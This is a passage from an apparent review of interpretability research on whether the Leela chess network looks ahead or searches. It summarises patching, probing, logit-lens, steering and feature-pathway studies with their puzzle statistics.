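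The untrained network is a fairly weak baseline because it does not compute even basic facts, such as which squares a rook attacks, and a probe could deduce part of the answer from those facts. The case for look-ahead is still convincing because the patching and attention experiments, which unlike the probe change Leela's move, identify the same squares as the probe.

### How much depends on the choice of puzzles

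The selected puzzles make up 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They chose puzzles that Leela solves because only then could they know which future moves to look for. The 92% therefore measures how well the right line can be read from the network when Leela finds it. It does not estimate how often Leela looks ahead successfully in ordinary games.

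The selection also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the chosen puzzles and 47% of the original set. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles. In those puzzles, the single attention weight in L12H12 also mattered less than the remaining 4,095 together, so this head may be partly specialised for sacrifices.

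These methods do not easily detect the opponent's reply. Patching the square where the reply lands had no comparable effect, even when that square differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that the network would rate the first move no lower if it missed the best reply. Either explanation could be true, but a search has to consider replies, because the value of a line depends on the opponent's best answer to it.

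### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on the same network with longer puzzles, grouped by which moves land on the same square. The mechanism varied greatly between groups. In three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece moved first and the third move goes elsewhere, patching the output of head L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73. This was the largest effect of any head in any group. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in the others.

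The effect of the fifth move's landing square ranged from almost none to strong, depending on the group. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what the network represents, and the evidence is much stronger for the third and fifth moves.

L12H12 responded to similar patterns of landing squares whether they occurred at the start of a line or two moves later, with some exceptions. This suggests the network has learned a reusable way to link moves instead of a separate rule for each distance into the future. But Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A network that had learned to recognise "knight check on g6 with a rook able to reach h4" would also need information about h4 when it scored the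 knight move.

Cruz also tested whether Leela follows more than one line, using puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and each move had a clear, separate continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the third move's landing square in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line.

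This is good evidence that the network can represent two lines at once, with each first move depending on its own continuation, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that damages one line automatically makes the other more likely. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back within each line separately.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

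Leela sometimes finds the right move at an intermediate layer but then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations directly to the network's output stage, skipping the later layers. This gives a choice of move for each layer.

These choices were surprisingly weak until near the final layer. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,117 after layer 11, then to 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from queen moves to captures, then to checks and a quiet rook move, and finally, at the last layer, to the correct knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of increasingly good rules of thumb than a search that examines candidates one by one.

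The team then applied Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output did not. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In each forgotten puzzle, the network gave more than 50% probability to the player's later moves once the first had been played, so it could find the rest of the line.

An intermediate layer might have found the correct move by luck, so the team repeated the look-ahead tests on the unsolved puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore still active and raised the probability of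 the correct move, but not enough to make it the network's top choice.

The moves that Leela abandoned were mostly aggressive. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured moves that improve features of the position, such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the late layers shifted towards safety. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they added a direction to the activations at layer 13 that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

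This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but the steering did more than recover solutions that a layer had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles so often reward sacrifices that a network that simply became more aggressive would solve more of them, whether or not a layer had already solved them. With the edit, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

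The training target does not explain the errors. On the forgotten puzzles, the search from Leela's training procedure gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a network that imitated the search perfectly would have played it. Leela probably learned that safe moves are usually better and applied this too broadly to positions unlike those in its training games. This preference for safe moves is useful elsewhere, since the full network plays much better than its penultimate layer.

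A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. A Decision Transformer that fails a stitching test could in principle have found the right route but still copied the usual behavior in its training data. Showing this would require evidence from its activations, because the failure is just as likely if the model never found the route. Conversely, finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict that it will act on the result.

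### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues studied a larger Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They approximated every attention and MLP layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any square. For each candidate move, they removed the active features one at a time to see which affected the move's probability, then traced how those features affected one another. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

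BT4 processes the knight sacrifice on g6 in much the same way as the earlier network. Its pathway includes features at h4 for the rook's attack, which feed back to g6, and features that represent the black pawn guarding g6. This result supports Jenner and colleagues' account of that puzzle, using a different method and a different network. However, the features only approximate the original layers, and in some layers they miss a substantial part of the activity.

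To see whether candidate moves share their calculations, the team compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Positions compared | Average overlap | Approximate number shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves almost equally likely | 8.39% | 15 |
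| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The pathways also had little effect on each other. In positions with a clearly preferred move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8%. The network seems to compute the scores for different moves largely in parallel.

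The output stage favours separate pathways for different moves because it calculates each move's score from that move's own two squares. These pathways would appear even if each one only recognised a familiar pattern. The network can still compare moves without the pathways interacting, because the last step converts all the scores into probabilities and the highest score wins. This counts as look-ahead only if each score reflects where the move would lead.

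In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the network takes an opponent's defence into account but still favours the wrong move. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the team edited the activations so that h7 appeared to be defended by a rook, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. The network was therefore using the fact that the rook did not defend h7.

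But when Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Ablating the feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers think the pawn made the network put too much weight on defence. A search just one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. BT4's accuracy on checkmates in one is 99.6%, so such errors are rare, but they suggest that the network weighs many clues about a move without reliably checking its result.

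### Training for play without search

If imitation makes Leela too cautious, training it on the results of its own games might correct this. Miłosz and colleagues continued training BT4 by having it play itself without search. They rewarded it for good results and penalised it for abandoning moves the original network considered promising. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. Playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly, by up to 17 Elo points.

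The retrained network improved almost entirely on positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. The original chose the wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 71% of them the right move was its second choice. The retrained network corrected about 41% of the positions where the original had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. This pattern fits better with a change in how the network ranks its existing candidates than with a new ability to find moves, although Miłosz and colleagues did not examine its activations.

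Training directly on puzzle solutions raised the network's puzzle accuracy further, to 96.8%, but lowered its rating in complete games by 258 Elo points. Puzzles are useful for finding look-ahead, but higher puzzle accuracy does not guarantee stronger play overall.

The team also measured how the original BT4 does on forced checkmates of different lengths. It has to find every move of the solution, with a separate pass for each. If the position after the first move and reply is about as hard as a typical puzzle one step shorter, dividing each score by the one before gives a rough accuracy for the first move alone:

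| Moves the player needs | Whole solution found | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The gradual decline fits Cruz's finding that information about more distant moves is weaker. However, the network still often plays the correct first move when checkmate is five of its own moves away, which is further ahead than anyone has found it to represent a sequence of moves. In such cases it may be recognising promising attacks without working out how they end.

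### How close this comes to search

Leela meets the standard for look-ahead in the puzzles Jenner and colleagues tested. It also partly meets Bush and colleagues' second condition for planning, because the third move's square carries information about whether the line works, and other heads seem to trace what the moved piece could do next.

Search would also require the network to follow several candidate lines, account for the opponent's best replies and choose by comparing the outcomes. Cruz's results suggest that it can follow two lines, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it scores moves in parallel. But the opponent's replies have shown little direct effect on its choice, and no one has found activations that represent the value of a whole line. Researchers also haven't seen Leela drop a line because it found a refutation and then turn to another, as the Sokoban network did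 over repeated computation. Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer, but this could be because later layers apply new heuristics.

The evidence therefore best supports look-ahead along one or a few short lines, combined with heuristics that sometimes outweigh it. A more direct test of search would use positions with two tempting sacrifices, where only one works and a small change to the board switches which one. If the network searches, its activations for each line should encode whether that line works before its preferred first move changes. Copying only that information from one board to the other should also change the move.

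Maia-3, a model trained by Monroe and colleagues, could be used to study look-ahead together with conditioning. It has the same square-by-square design as Leela, but it was trained to predict human moves, which it does correctly 57.1% of the time. It also takes the players' ratings as an input, much as a Decision Transformer takes a target return. Researchers could give it the knight puzzle with a low rating and then with a high one, and patch h4 each time. If h4 mattered only at the high rating, the requested skill level would be controlling whether the model looks ahead.
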